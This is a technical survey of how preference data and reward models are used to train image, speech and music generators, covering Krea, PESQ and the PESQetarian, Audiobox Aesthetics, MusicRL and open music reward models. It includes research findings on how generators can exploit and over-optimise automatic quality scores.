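According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), Krea associates mixed preferences with simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and a narrow range of colours, often called the "AI look". To avoid this look, Krea tuned the generator towards a definite artistic direction with fewer than a million carefully chosen examples. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes this as intentional mode collapse. The generator learns a wide range of styles in its original training, and the tuning then narrows that range.

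This replaces the average person's taste with Krea's, which suits users who share it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model matches one of the company's best commercial generators in human preference tests, but gives no figures. Such tests also measure average appeal, which the model wasn't meant to maximize.

Guo and colleagues' results are better evidence because they come from outside the company. FLUX.1 Krea followed 78% of the unusual prompts, compared with 56% for the standard FLUX, and its ordinary pictures scored about the same. But it started from a rawer version of FLUX, which may already have been better at such prompts.

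### How Krea 2 uses human choices

Krea trained its next generator from scratch. Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that they wanted a wide range of styles that users could explore, whereas FLUX.1 Krea aimed for a single strong style.

Lee and colleagues start with the training pictures. They argue that aesthetic filters, such as the LAION predictor, can score deliberate blur as a defect. They use no aesthetic filter in the earliest stage, when pictures are small, and later use one only to drop extremely poor pictures, without giving extra weight to high-scoring ones. A bad picture can be useful if its caption describes the fault accurately, because the generator learns what the fault looks like and users can steer away from it. Lee and colleagues also remove AI-generated pictures, since even a small proportion biased the model's output.

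The developers then train for taste, first by fine-tuning on a small set of attractive pictures picked by hand, then by training on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. Most pairs include at least one picture from the generator itself. The first round of training on pairs uses automatically created ones, and the second uses only choices by Krea's own annotators, who know the generator's strengths and quirks. They can probably spot recurring faults that an outsider would miss, but their shared taste will also shape the result. The report doesn't describe how many annotators there are or how often they agree.

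### When DPO makes both pictures less likely

Lee and colleagues encountered the weakness of DPO mentioned earlier. Its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two pictures' likelihoods, so training can lower both likelihoods as long as it lowers the rejected picture's more.

Take the DPO formula with β set to 1, and compare two possible results of training:

| Result of training | Preferred picture | Rejected picture | Gap | DPO loss |
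|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0.69 |
| A | Twice as likely | Unchanged | log 2 = 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B | Half as likely | A tenth as likely | log 5 = 1.61 | 0.18 |

Result B has the lower loss, although the generator now produces the preferred picture half as often. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability removed from both pictures goes to other pictures that no annotator has seen.

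Lee and colleagues report that their generator consistently lowered the likelihood of both pictures in a pair, whichever mixture of pairs they used. They note that this would be fine if both pictures were worse than what the generator usually makes, but often they aren't. The generator drifted from what it had learned in its original training, and fine-grained visual noise appeared late in the process.

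Their remedy, STPO, changes the DPO formula and adds a second loss. They don't publish either change. A simple way to get a similar effect, which may differ from theirs, is to charge the generator directly for making the preferred picture less likely:

total loss = DPO loss − λ log(p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺))

Here p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺) is the factor by which the probability of the preferred picture x⁺ has changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, result A has a total loss of 0.41 − 0.69 = −0.28 and result B has 0.18 + 0.69 = 0.87, so training now favours A.

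### Rewards for sound structure and variety

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues combine four rewards: one for general appeal, trained on the preference data from the previous stage, and one each for following the prompt, lettering and avoiding artifacts. A judge model scores how well the prompt is followed by checking a list of specific requirements instead of giving one overall mark.

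Krea added the artifact reward after finding that training only for appeal and prompt-following could produce extra fingers and malformed limbs, which general-purpose judges often missed. Hong and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by improving the question they asked an existing model, while Krea trained a separate model to detect structural errors.

The developers also remove prompts whose pictures all get similar scores. This may help with the problem *Pref-GRPO* described, in which dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes trivial differences look important.

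Krea 2 gets some of its variety from a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the image generator. An expander given "a cat on a roof" could describe a watercolour at dawn one time and a grainy night photograph the next. But Lee and colleagues trained their expander partly on the quality of the resulting pictures, and an expander trained this way can learn that one safe style always scores well.

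To prevent this, they reward differences between the pictures made from the same request. A recognition network called DINOv3 turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the reward is higher when the lists are further apart. They tried reducing the weight of this reward during training, but the pictures quickly became alike once it was too small, so they kept the reward active throughout. The loss of variety suggests that the expander hadn't learned to keep its outputs varied without this reward, and that the other rewards kept pushing it towards a single style.

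### What Krea has measured

The report supports its network design choices with charts comparing the alternatives. For STPO, the artifact reward and the diversity reward, it describes what the developers saw but gives no comparable figures. A reader can't tell how much less noise STPO produces than DPO, or how many malformed hands the artifact reward prevents.

The main outside evidence on Krea 2 is a leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where people vote between pairs of images. Krea 2 is in the top ten and second among independent labs according to the report, but first among independent labs according to Krea's code page. The ranks may come from different dates. Either one is good evidence that many people like the images, but comparing single images can't measure variety, which was the main goal.

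Krea has offered examples as evidence that its images are varied. AI Engineer (2026) describes a talk with a slide showing four burning skulls from Krea 2, all different, above four from ChatGPT with similar compositions. One hand-picked prompt is weak evidence, but Krea could measure variety across many prompts with the DINOv3 score.

### A score for each user

Personalised reward models keep everyone's choices but stop treating them as one person's. A simple version adds a personal part to the shared score:

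score for user u = shared score + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The x's measure qualities of the picture, such as how colourful or abstract it is, and the w's are that user's own weights. A user who loves muted colours gets a negative weight for colourfulness. The weights start at zero, so a new user gets the average taste, and each choice the user makes adjusts the weights. The answers to VisionReward's 61 questions could supply the x's, although VisionReward fits one set of weights for everyone.

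The number of choices each person must make decides whether this is practical. Leder and colleagues' figures for abstract paintings allow a rough estimate. Suppose private taste depends on 20 independent qualities of equal importance, and the network measures all of them perfectly. If the system already knows the average taste, its accuracy at predicting one person's choices would rise roughly like this:

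| Choices collected from the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 30 | 70% |
| 60 | 74% |
| 150 | 79% |
| 300 | 81% |
| Unlimited | 83% |

Real systems will need more choices, because no network measures every relevant quality, and doubling the number of qualities doubles the choices needed. But the first few dozen choices bring a large part of the gain. Pick-a-Pic's users made an average of 133 choices each, though *Personalize at Test Time* fitted its personal models only to the most active users. The gain would be smaller for faces, because people agree more about them.

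Midjourney offers this general kind of personalisation. Users build a profile by choosing the image they prefer from each pair, and the generator adapts its pictures to that profile.

A personal score is easier to over-optimise than a shared one because it is learned from far less data. If someone's 60 choices happen to include many sunsets, the model may learn that they like orange, and a generator optimised heavily for its score will make its images orange. Limiting the size of the personal weights reduces this risk but also makes the score less personal.

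Personal scores also wouldn't solve the problem that Guo and colleagues tested. An illustrator who normally likes clean, bright pictures may need a filthy street for one commission, and a score based on their past choices would rate that picture lower. For such cases, Krea 2 lets users supply reference pictures for a single request and set how strongly each one influences the style. This requires no record of the user's taste, but the user has to find a suitable picture first.

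## Scores for sound quality: PESQ and Audiobox Aesthetics

Long before generated images needed grading, engineers used automatic scores to judge how speech sounded after a telephone network or a compression program had processed it, because listening tests are slow and expensive. The best-known of these older scores, PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), is mostly built by hand. Audiobox Aesthetics, which Meta released in 2025, was trained on people's ratings, as the image scores were.

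### How PESQ compares two recordings

PESQ needs a clean recording of someone speaking and a processed version of the same recording. It estimates the mean opinion score that listeners would give the processed one. It first matches the two in loudness and timing, so that a copy doesn't lose marks for being quieter or slightly late. It then uses a model of hearing to estimate how loud each band of frequencies would sound at each moment, and measures the differences between the recordings. In the original standard, the last step is

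score = 4.5 − 0.1 × disturbance − 0.0309 × added disturbance

The first disturbance counts all audible differences. The second counts only sound that the processing added, which bothers listeners more than sound it removed. If the two disturbances are 10 and 20, the score is 4.5 − 1 − 0.6, or 2.9. PESQ's designers chose the weights on the disturbances to fit listeners' ratings, but designed the rest of the calculation themselves.

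The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) covers narrow-band telephone speech. The ITU deleted it in January 2024 as out of date and refers users to a successor, POLQA. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) say researchers still use PESQ widely, and they found that different versions can give significantly different scores.

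### The PESQetarian

A speech enhancer is a network that removes noise from recordings of speech. In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained the same network in three ways on a standard collection of noisy speech. They trained one copy to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean waveform. They trained the second, the PESQetarian, only to maximise a slightly modified version of PESQ that has a gradient. To search deliberately for loopholes in PESQ, they rewarded the third for combining a high PESQ score with heavy distortion.

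| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | Speech-to-distortion ratio | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.4 dB | 8.3% |
| Squared-error network | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 18.8 dB | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | −19.8 dB | 8.5% |

DNSMOS is a network that predicts listeners' ratings without a clean reference, and word errors were measured with a speech recogniser. The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but it did worse than the unprocessed noisy speech on every other measure in the table. The distortion ratio probably exaggerates the damage. It compares waveforms point by point, while PESQ compares loudness, so the PESQetarian could alter the waveform in ways that people may not hear.

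Ten audio experts rated versions of ten recordings from 0 to 100, without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated the squared-error network best of the three networks and both PESQ-trained networks below the noisy original. The PESQetarian came last, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts.

De Oliveira and colleagues didn't establish why those artifacts raise PESQ, but they did work out what the third network was doing. It put a very loud click at the start of each recording. PESQ matches loudness by comparing the total power of the two recordings, and the click has so much power that PESQ treats the whole recording as far too loud and badly underestimates the noise in the rest. The click itself doesn't lower the score, because PESQ cuts recordings into short windows that fade in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

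This trick doesn't require a network. When the researchers replaced the first sample of each noisy recording with the number 666 and changed nothing else, PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46. That score would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

They also repaired the fault in their version of PESQ by estimating loudness from the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead of their sum. This made it almost immune to clicks, and its scores still correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. A learned score is much harder to repair this way because no single line of code sets the loudness. The loudness repair doesn't stop the PESQetarian, though, which exploits a different flaw. When the researchers adjusted six recordings directly, without the network and with clicks ruled out, PESQ still rose from 1.91 to 3.76 while all the other quality measures fell.

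### Four questions instead of one

PESQ can't grade a newly generated song, because there is no clean original to compare it with. Audiobox Aesthetics needs only the recording, and gives it four scores from 1 to 10. Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, argue that one overall rating is too vague. A scratchy recording of a wonderful singer might get a low mark from someone who listens for noise and a high mark from someone who listens to the singing, and the average hides the reason. After consulting audio professionals and running pilot studies, they settled on four questions:

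- Production quality is technical: whether the sound is clear, free of hiss and distortion, balanced between bass and treble, and well placed in stereo.
- Production complexity is the number of components. One person speaking is simple, while a symphony or a podcast with music and effects is complex.
- Content enjoyment covers emotional impact, skill and originality, but the guidelines make personal taste the final test.
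- Content usefulness asks raters to imagine making high-quality videos for YouTube or Instagram, and to say how likely they would be to use the audio.

Meta collected ratings of about 97,000 clips (roughly 500 hours), split evenly between speech, music and other sounds. Three people rated each clip. To qualify, the 158 raters had to score production quality and complexity much as experts did, with a correlation above 0.7. They weren't tested on enjoyment because it has no correct answer. They also heard dozens of example clips with suggested scores, which should limit drift in how they used the scale. Meta equalised the volume and shuffled the three kinds of audio together so that scores would be comparable across them.

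The predictor is a 12-layer network that processes ten seconds at a time and averages the results. It first converts every recording to one channel at 16,000 samples a second, which removes the stereo effect and everything above 8,000 hertz. It therefore cannot measure some of the qualities that raters were told to judge.

To test it, Meta had ten trained annotators rate each of 2,950 real clips. Ten annotators also rated a collection of 500 sounds and 500 pieces of music, four-fifths of them generated. These are the correlations between each predicted score and people's ratings on the same question:

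| Test clips | Production quality | Production complexity | Content enjoyment | Content usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Real sounds | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Real music | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mostly generated sounds | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mostly generated music | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Agreement is clearly lower in the last two rows. Tjandra and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the predictor without any generated audio, which is what a reward model has to score.

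The split into four scores is only partly successful because, although complexity is clearly separate, the other three overlap. For real speech, the usefulness score predicts people's ratings of production quality slightly better than the production-quality score does. In music, people's overall ratings correlated at 0.85 with other people's enjoyment ratings, so a single overall question mostly measures enjoyment. For sounds, the correlation was only 0.58, so the case for separate questions is stronger.

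*CoTTAGE* (2026) reports that none of the four scores correlates strongly with overall ratings of generated sound, and that enjoyment correlates best on one test set and usefulness on another. None of them is therefore a dependable substitute for an overall rating. Audiobox Aesthetics does better on speech. On a set of mostly synthetic Chinese speech, its enjoyment score correlated at 0.77 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.63 for the best speech-only predictor Meta tested, even though most of Audiobox's training speech was English.

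### Filtering the data or labelling it

Tjandra and colleagues used the production-quality score to improve the training data for three generators, one each for speech, sounds and music. One approach removed the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the recordings. The other kept every recording but added a label such as "Audio quality: 7.4" to its description, and the trained generator was then prompted for high quality. Three listeners compared each of 200 pairs of clips, with ties allowed. The table shows the percentage of verdicts favoring the new generator minus the percentage favoring an ordinary one. The margins of error are between 7 and 10 points.

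| Training data | Speech | Sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter removed | +13 | +9 | +10 |
| Lowest half removed | +16 | +7 | +21 |
| Labelled, request at the 75th percentile | +22 | +18 | +41 |
| Labelled, request at the 90th percentile | +45 | +19 | +24 |

Labelling the poor recordings generally worked better than removing them, because the generator still learned from them. Removing half the speech data raised the word error rate from 3.0% to 5.1%, while the labelled versions stayed just below 3%. Removing half of the 18,000 hours of music did not measurably worsen the match with the prompt, probably because 9,000 hours was still plenty. For sounds, a direct comparison found no clear difference between labelling and removing half the data.

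In the music results, listeners heard a smaller improvement when the requested score was higher.

Other developers have used Audiobox scores to train generators or select their outputs. *SMART* (2025) tunes a music generator on the content enjoyment score, and *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses production quality as one of several rewards. In *SCORE* (2025), selecting generated sounds for production quality raised all four Audiobox scores by about 10%. But with best-of-N selection, the selected sounds matched their prompts less well than unselected sounds did, according to an independent measure.

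### Training speech systems on predicted ratings

Most experiments with reinforcement learning in this area use speech, for which several networks already predict mean opinion scores. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, tuned a speech enhancer that generates audio tokens. They used a method related to GRPO and compared four rewards: DNSMOS, a similar predictor called UTMOS, the accuracy of a speech recogniser's transcript, and the sum of all three. Then 21 people listened to pairs of results and picked the better one in each pair.

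| Reward | Elo rating from listeners' choices |
|---|---|
| All three | 1571 |
| Transcript accuracy | 1541 |
| UTMOS | 1494 |
| Untuned | 1476 |
| DNSMOS | 1335 |

Training on DNSMOS made the speech sound worse to listeners, who preferred it to the untuned version in only about a third of comparisons. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that a system can raise its DNSMOS score by suppressing noise superficially, but they don't describe what the listeners disliked. The advantage of combining rewards is less certain. Each listener judged ten pairs, for a total of about 210 choices across ten pairings, and the system trained on the combined reward won only 52.5% of its comparisons with the one trained on transcript accuracy.

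*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes the defects more clearly. Its reward model was trained on expert demonstrations of how to speak to older people, and was not a general predictor of ratings. After tuning, the generated speech was longer and had more silences, as plots of the sound showed. Older listeners gave it some of the lowest ratings in the test, yet the reward model scored generated speech at about 3.5 and the real recording at 2.7.

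Researchers often respond to such failures by adding more scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) did so in *FlowSE-GRPO* after training on DNSMOS alone produced what they call an "implausible" rise, but they ran no listening test. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* that several predictors can fail together. They used gradient ascent to alter finished recordings from seven speech enhancers so that four predictors' scores would rise at once. All four rose, one by more than a point on its five-point scale, while a fifth predictor they hadn't optimised changed by at most 0.03. Eleven listeners heard no improvement, although the same test detected a difference between two of the enhancers. The changes would still have lifted a baseline system from 13th to 6th in a public competition. Reinforcement learning might not produce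 the same changes as this gradient search.

Predictors also differ in how easily a system can exploit them. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) used reinforcement learning to find small changes that raise a predictor's score while an independent measure gets worse. This worked on 90% of recordings for NISQA, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. In a separate experiment, they tuned an enhancer on another predictor, and PESQ fell by 0.23 while NISQA rose by 0.34. If PESQ was right, NISQA would have been a misleading held-out score, but they didn't check with listeners.

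Training on a predicted rating can work. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tuned a speech generator on UTMOS, with its original training error as a penalty:

reward = α × UTMOS − β × denoising error

The penalty works much like a KL penalty, and α and β set the balance. UTMOS rose from 2.90 to 3.65 and the held-out NISQA score from 3.74 to 4.02. Eleven people compared 20 pairs of outputs, each with one from the original generator and one from an earlier version of the tuned generator. They preferred the tuned version 67% of the time and the original 14%, and otherwise heard little difference. The original generator scored well below real speech on UTMOS, where real speech scores 4.20, so it had obvious faults to correct. Weak image generators likewise gained more from training on HPS than strong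 ones did.

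## MusicRL: learning from 300,000 listener choices

A clean recording can still be dull music. To find out what listeners enjoy, Google DeepMind collected their choices between generated clips and used them to tune a music generator. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, the first large use of human feedback in music generation.

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an earlier, smaller experiment, from late 2019 and early 2020, that used about 7,400 ratings of tunes written in a text notation. In a blind test, tunes from the tuned generator won only 93 of 210 comparisons. The reward model was also easy to exploit, because it apparently never learned to penalize repeating the same few notes. The experimenter suspected that the main problem was too few ratings, and MusicRL had about 40 times as many.

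Google still uses human feedback on its music generators. Google DeepMind (2026) lists this feedback among the safety measures for one of them, Lyria 3, but doesn't say whether Google also uses it to make the music more appealing.

### Trophies in a public app

Google opened its MusicLM generator to the public in May 2023 through the AI Test Kitchen app. The launch announcement, *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM* by Yim and Manickavasagam (2023), invited people to type a prompt such as "soulful jazz for a dinner party", listen to two versions and give a trophy to the one they liked better. Each clip lasted 20 seconds. The trophy was optional, and the app gave no criteria for awarding it.

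Cideron and colleagues kept only the choices of users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs. They mention feedback from hundreds of thousands of users, which would mean an average of only one or two choices each, far too few to learn any one person's taste. Herremans and Roy call the dataset the largest known collection of human preferences for generated music, but Google has kept it private. Outside researchers have had to train later reward models, such as TuneJury, on open data.

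Cideron and colleagues give several reasons for preferring users to paid raters. Crowdsourcing services often employ people in countries where the product isn't available, and musical taste varies between cultures. Users are also curious about the music they asked for, while raters are doing a job and need specific instructions, which can bias their answers. Cost also limits paid collections, often to fewer than 100,000 comparisons, while a popular app can gather far more.

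Cideron and colleagues warn that one demographic group could dominate the votes and crowd out the styles other people prefer. The app also refused certain prompts that named artists or included vocals, according to 9to5Google (2023). The choices may therefore provide little information about singing, although about a third of the 101 prompts in the project's final listening test ask for singing or rapping.

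Optional votes also leave out whatever people don't bother to judge. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied this on Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio, where listeners could rate each song from one to five stars. They asked 5,400 listeners how often they rated songs they felt a certain way about:

| Feeling about the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
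|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Hate | 78% |

The researchers then had each listener rate ten random songs. Listeners gave these songs four or five stars many times less often than songs they had chosen to rate. Part of this difference arose because listeners could steer their station towards music they liked. When the same person rated the same song in both settings, the two ratings usually agreed, so the listeners hadn't simply become harsher.

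Users give a trophy to one of two clips, so the equivalent bias is towards pairs in which one clip stood out. Users who found the clips equally good or bad had little reason to vote. The dataset therefore probably underrepresents closely matched pairs, which would make its choices easier to predict. It also doesn't record when a user disliked both clips, because a trophy only marks the preferred one.

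### Three rewards

MusicLM generates music as tokens, like MusicGen, but it uses two kinds. Semantic tokens hold the long-range structure of the music, and acoustic tokens hold the sound. Cideron and colleagues tuned the network that predicts the semantic tokens and the coarser acoustic ones, and left the finest detail to a separate network. The generator made 30-second clips, which they scored in three ways:

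- **Text match.** A network called MuLan measures how well music matches a description, much as CLIP does for pictures, and gives a score between −1 and 1. MuLan works on ten-second clips, so the reward is the average over three segments.
- **Acoustic quality.** A second network predicts a mean opinion score from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on 5,000 clips, some by human musicians and some by MusicLM. Three raters marked each clip, judging only the sound and not the music.
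- **User preference.** The reward model takes the prompt and the clip's tokens and returns one number. The researchers trained it on the app's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The preference model started as a copy of MusicLM. When the researchers started from random weights instead, it did no better than chance, even with 285,000 training pairs. A trophy shows only which clip the listener preferred, which seems to be too little information for a network to learn about music from scratch. Training took 10,000 steps of 32 pairs, slightly more than one pass through the data.

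### Training against the rewards

Training needs only prompts, because the generator makes all the music itself. Most of the prompts were sentences that LaMDA, a Google language model, had written about 150,000 popular songs. The researchers added the 300,000 prompts from the app's users. In simplified form, training maximises

(1 − α) × average reward − α × KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator)

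where α sets the strength of the KL penalty. Cideron and colleagues set it to 0.001.

A clip receives its reward only when it is finished, so MusicRL uses a critic, as TDPO does for images. The critic predicts the final reward from the tokens generated so far, and training makes the next token more probable if the finished clip's reward is higher than predicted.

The researchers made three tuned versions. They trained MusicRL-R on rewards for text match and quality, rescaling the quality score to run from 0 to 1 because the two rewards worked best together on the same scale. They trained MusicRL-U on user preference. To make MusicRL-RU, they trained MusicRL-R further on user preference, which worked better than training on all three rewards at once.

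### How well the model predicts a choice

On 15,000 choices held back from training, the preference model picked the user's favourite 60% of the time. The researchers then listened to 156 of the users' pairs and also agreed with the user 60% of the time. With so few pairs, that second figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Cideron and colleagues contrast this with the 73–77% agreement on which of two text summaries is better, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In that study, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The comparison is rough because the summary figures exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent, and because the MusicRL team was comparing its taste with that of strangers who interpreted the prompts in their own ways. For example, "upbeat workout music"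 could mean a guitar solo or a techno track.

If any two people agree 60% of the time, a perfect reward model could predict up to 72% of choices, so disagreement doesn't necessarily limit accuracy to the 60% this model reached.

### What listeners responded to

To find out what drove listeners' choices, Cideron and colleagues retrained the preference model with less information. They also tested how often listeners chose the clip with the higher text match or quality score.

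| Method of predicting the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preference model with the prompt and 20 seconds of music | 60% |
| The same without the prompt | About the same |
| Preference model with 3 to 5 seconds of music | 56% |
| Higher quality score | 53.3% |
| Higher text match | 51.6% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The researchers conclude that a close match with the prompt wasn't a main reason for people's choices. That holds for these pairs, but users may still care about getting what they asked for. The same generator made both clips from the same prompt, so they usually matched it about equally well. If a user had asked for a string quartet and got one string quartet and one punk song, they might well have chosen the clip that matched the prompt.

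The same caution applies to sound quality, since both clips came from one generator, but the shortened clips provide extra evidence. Sound quality stays fairly constant through a clip, so Cideron and colleagues reason that a few seconds should be enough to judge it. By that reasoning, the model must have been using something else, such as how a melody develops, because its accuracy fell on shorter clips. Another possibility is that a longer clip has more room for an occasional glitch. The opening three to five seconds still gave the model 6 of the 10 points by which it beats guessing.

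Cideron and colleagues attribute the rest to "musicality", or general pleasantness, and say the results show how subjective musical taste is. But they never measured musicality separately, and use the word for whatever text match and quality don't explain. That remainder doesn't have to be subjective. The preference model gives a clip the same score for every listener, so the amount by which it beats the other two scores must reflect taste that many users share.

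### What the raters preferred

For the final test, the researchers hired raters with more than six years' experience listening to varied styles of music. The raters heard two clips made from the same prompt by different versions of the generator, and gave each clip a single score from 1 to 5 based on text match, sound quality and overall appeal. Three raters judged the clips for each of the 101 prompts, giving 303 comparisons for each pair of versions.

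| Version | Trained on | Win rate against untuned MusicLM | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | – | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | Text match and quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | User preference | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | All three | 87% | 3.82 |

The win rates leave out ties. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, lost 12.9% and tied the rest, so its win rate is 65/(65 + 12.9), or 83%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 76%. MusicRL-RU had win rates of 66% against MusicRL-R and 62% against MusicRL-U, so the users' choices added something the other two rewards lacked.

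The test probably favoured MusicRL-R, because the raters had instructions to consider text match and sound quality, the two qualities it was trained on. MusicRL-U got the same average rating without training on either score. But Cideron and colleagues had wanted to avoid this kind of judge when collecting data. They acknowledge the mismatch and suggest measuring the improvement with users.

Automatic scores give some idea of what each kind of training changed:

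| Reward used in training | Predicted quality (1 to 5) | Text match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| Text match | 4.1 | 0.71 |
| Quality | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Text match and quality | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| User preference | 4.0 | 0.55 |

Training on user preference raised predicted quality by half a point, although quality alone predicted only 53.3% of the users' choices. A slight tendency to choose the cleaner clip is hard to see in one vote but becomes clear over 300,000. Better sound may therefore account for much of MusicRL-U's success with the raters.

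### How a weak predictor can improve a generator

A score that predicts listeners' choices correctly only 60% of the time can still be useful for training. That figure is for pairs of ordinary clips, whose scores are often close together. Training moves the generator towards clips that score much higher than usual, and a large gap in score predicts listeners' choices more reliably than a small one.

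Best-of-N selection shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that scores and liking both follow bell curves, and that the score predicts 60% of choices between random clips. A listener would then prefer the top scorer to an ordinary clip this often:

| Clips to pick from | Listener prefers the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 32 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 77% |

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which can shift the output at least as far as picking the best sample from a batch. MusicRL-U's 74% win rate is therefore plausible with a reward model that is 60% accurate.

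Accidental votes for the wrong clip also do little harm in a large dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this on text by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some training pairs, and found that reward models were fairly robust to the swaps.

Accuracy is also only part of what makes a score useful for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a score barely separates the outputs a generator usually makes, even if it ranks them perfectly. They measure the separation by the variance of the scores:

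reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times longer. In experiments with language models, training on an imperfect score with a wide spread sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward. A music score that is right only 60% of the time could likewise be more useful than a more accurate one that gives every clip nearly the same mark.

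### Over-optimisation, and choosing by ear

The calculation for best-of-N selection assumes that the score's errors are random, which wasn't true in longer training. Cideron and colleagues report that training began to over-optimise the preference score in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise at all.

Training on user preference raised the average preference score from −1.5 to more than 1.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 3 points means that 95% of users would prefer the new clips. Among raters, the preference rate for MusicRL-U was 74%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the raters weren't users and the version they heard may have scored below the peak. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that part of the rise in score wasn't a real improvement.

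Text match fell only slightly at first, but it dropped sharply as training on user preference continued. In the ablations, the preference model predicts users' choices about as well without the prompt, so it has probably learned little about whether a clip fits the prompt. A generator would then lose almost no reward by drifting from the prompt, which may explain the drop. If both clips in a pair usually fitted the prompt about equally well, the users' votes contained little information about fit.

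Optimising sound quality alone also led to over-training. After 10,000 steps, the clips' predicted quality was high, but their scores from the preference model, which was held out of this training, began to fall. The raters heard only the versions that the researchers had selected, so there is no human measure of how bad the over-trained clips sounded.

The KL penalty didn't prevent these problems, perhaps because it was weak. The researchers' charts show KL values of up to about 60. If those are in the same units as the objective, an α of 0.001 makes the penalty at most about 0.06, which is tiny compared with a 3-point rise in the preference score.

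The researchers could not use any of the automatic scores alone to decide when to stop training. Training over-optimised the preference score, and the other two scores barely predict which clip a listener will choose. So the researchers looked at all the scores, listened to clips from different stages of training and picked the best versions by hand. They chose MusicRL-R after 10,000 of its 20,000 steps, MusicRL-U after 2,000 of 5,000, and MusicRL-RU after 1,000.

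Noticing a fault that runs through most of a generator's output, such as ignoring the prompt, is easier than choosing between two good clips. The team could therefore plausibly catch such faults by ear, even though it agreed with users on only 60% of pairs. But its own taste also helped decide which versions the raters heard, and another team might have chosen different ones.

Cideron and colleagues also suggest collecting new listener choices during training. All 300,000 existing choices were between clips from a different version of MusicLM, so the preference model was trained without any data on how people react to the tuned generator's music. If users compared the tuned generator's own clips, the preference model could be trained to detect new faults as they appeared.

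## Open reward models for music: TuneJury and CMI-RewardBench

Researchers without access to MusicRL's listener choices have built music reward models from smaller public datasets. Two appeared in 2026, TuneJury, which was trained only on human judgements, and CMI-RM, which was trained mostly on labels generated by another AI model and comes with the benchmark CMI-RewardBench.

### Four public collections of judgements

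| Collection | Judgements | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Music Arena | 2,800 comparisons by December 2025 | Visitors to a website, using their own prompts |
| MusicPrefs | About 2,500 pairs | Crowdworkers who didn't see the prompts |
| AIME | 15,600 pairs | Crowdworkers |
| SongEval | 2,399 songs, each rated on five qualities | 16 people with musical training |

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where anyone can type a prompt and hear tracks from two generators. The site hides the tracks' lengths and delivers both at once, so a faster generator gains no advantage. Visitors must play at least four seconds of each track before voting. They can pick either one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Anyone who picks a winner can download it, which encourages decisive votes. The researchers planned to publish the votes every month and expected Americans and AI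 enthusiasts to be overrepresented.

The "both are bad" option records when a listener finds neither clip good, which MusicRL's trophies did not. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a project with the same lead author, reports that visitors chose this option in a quarter of comparisons in April 2026. The developers of both reward models dropped these votes because they don't pick a winner.

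The MusicPrefs crowdworkers compared clips for fidelity and musicality. They never saw the prompts, so their choices can't reflect how well a clip matched its prompt. AIME is by far the largest collection of pairs, and 2,400 of its pairs include a real recording.

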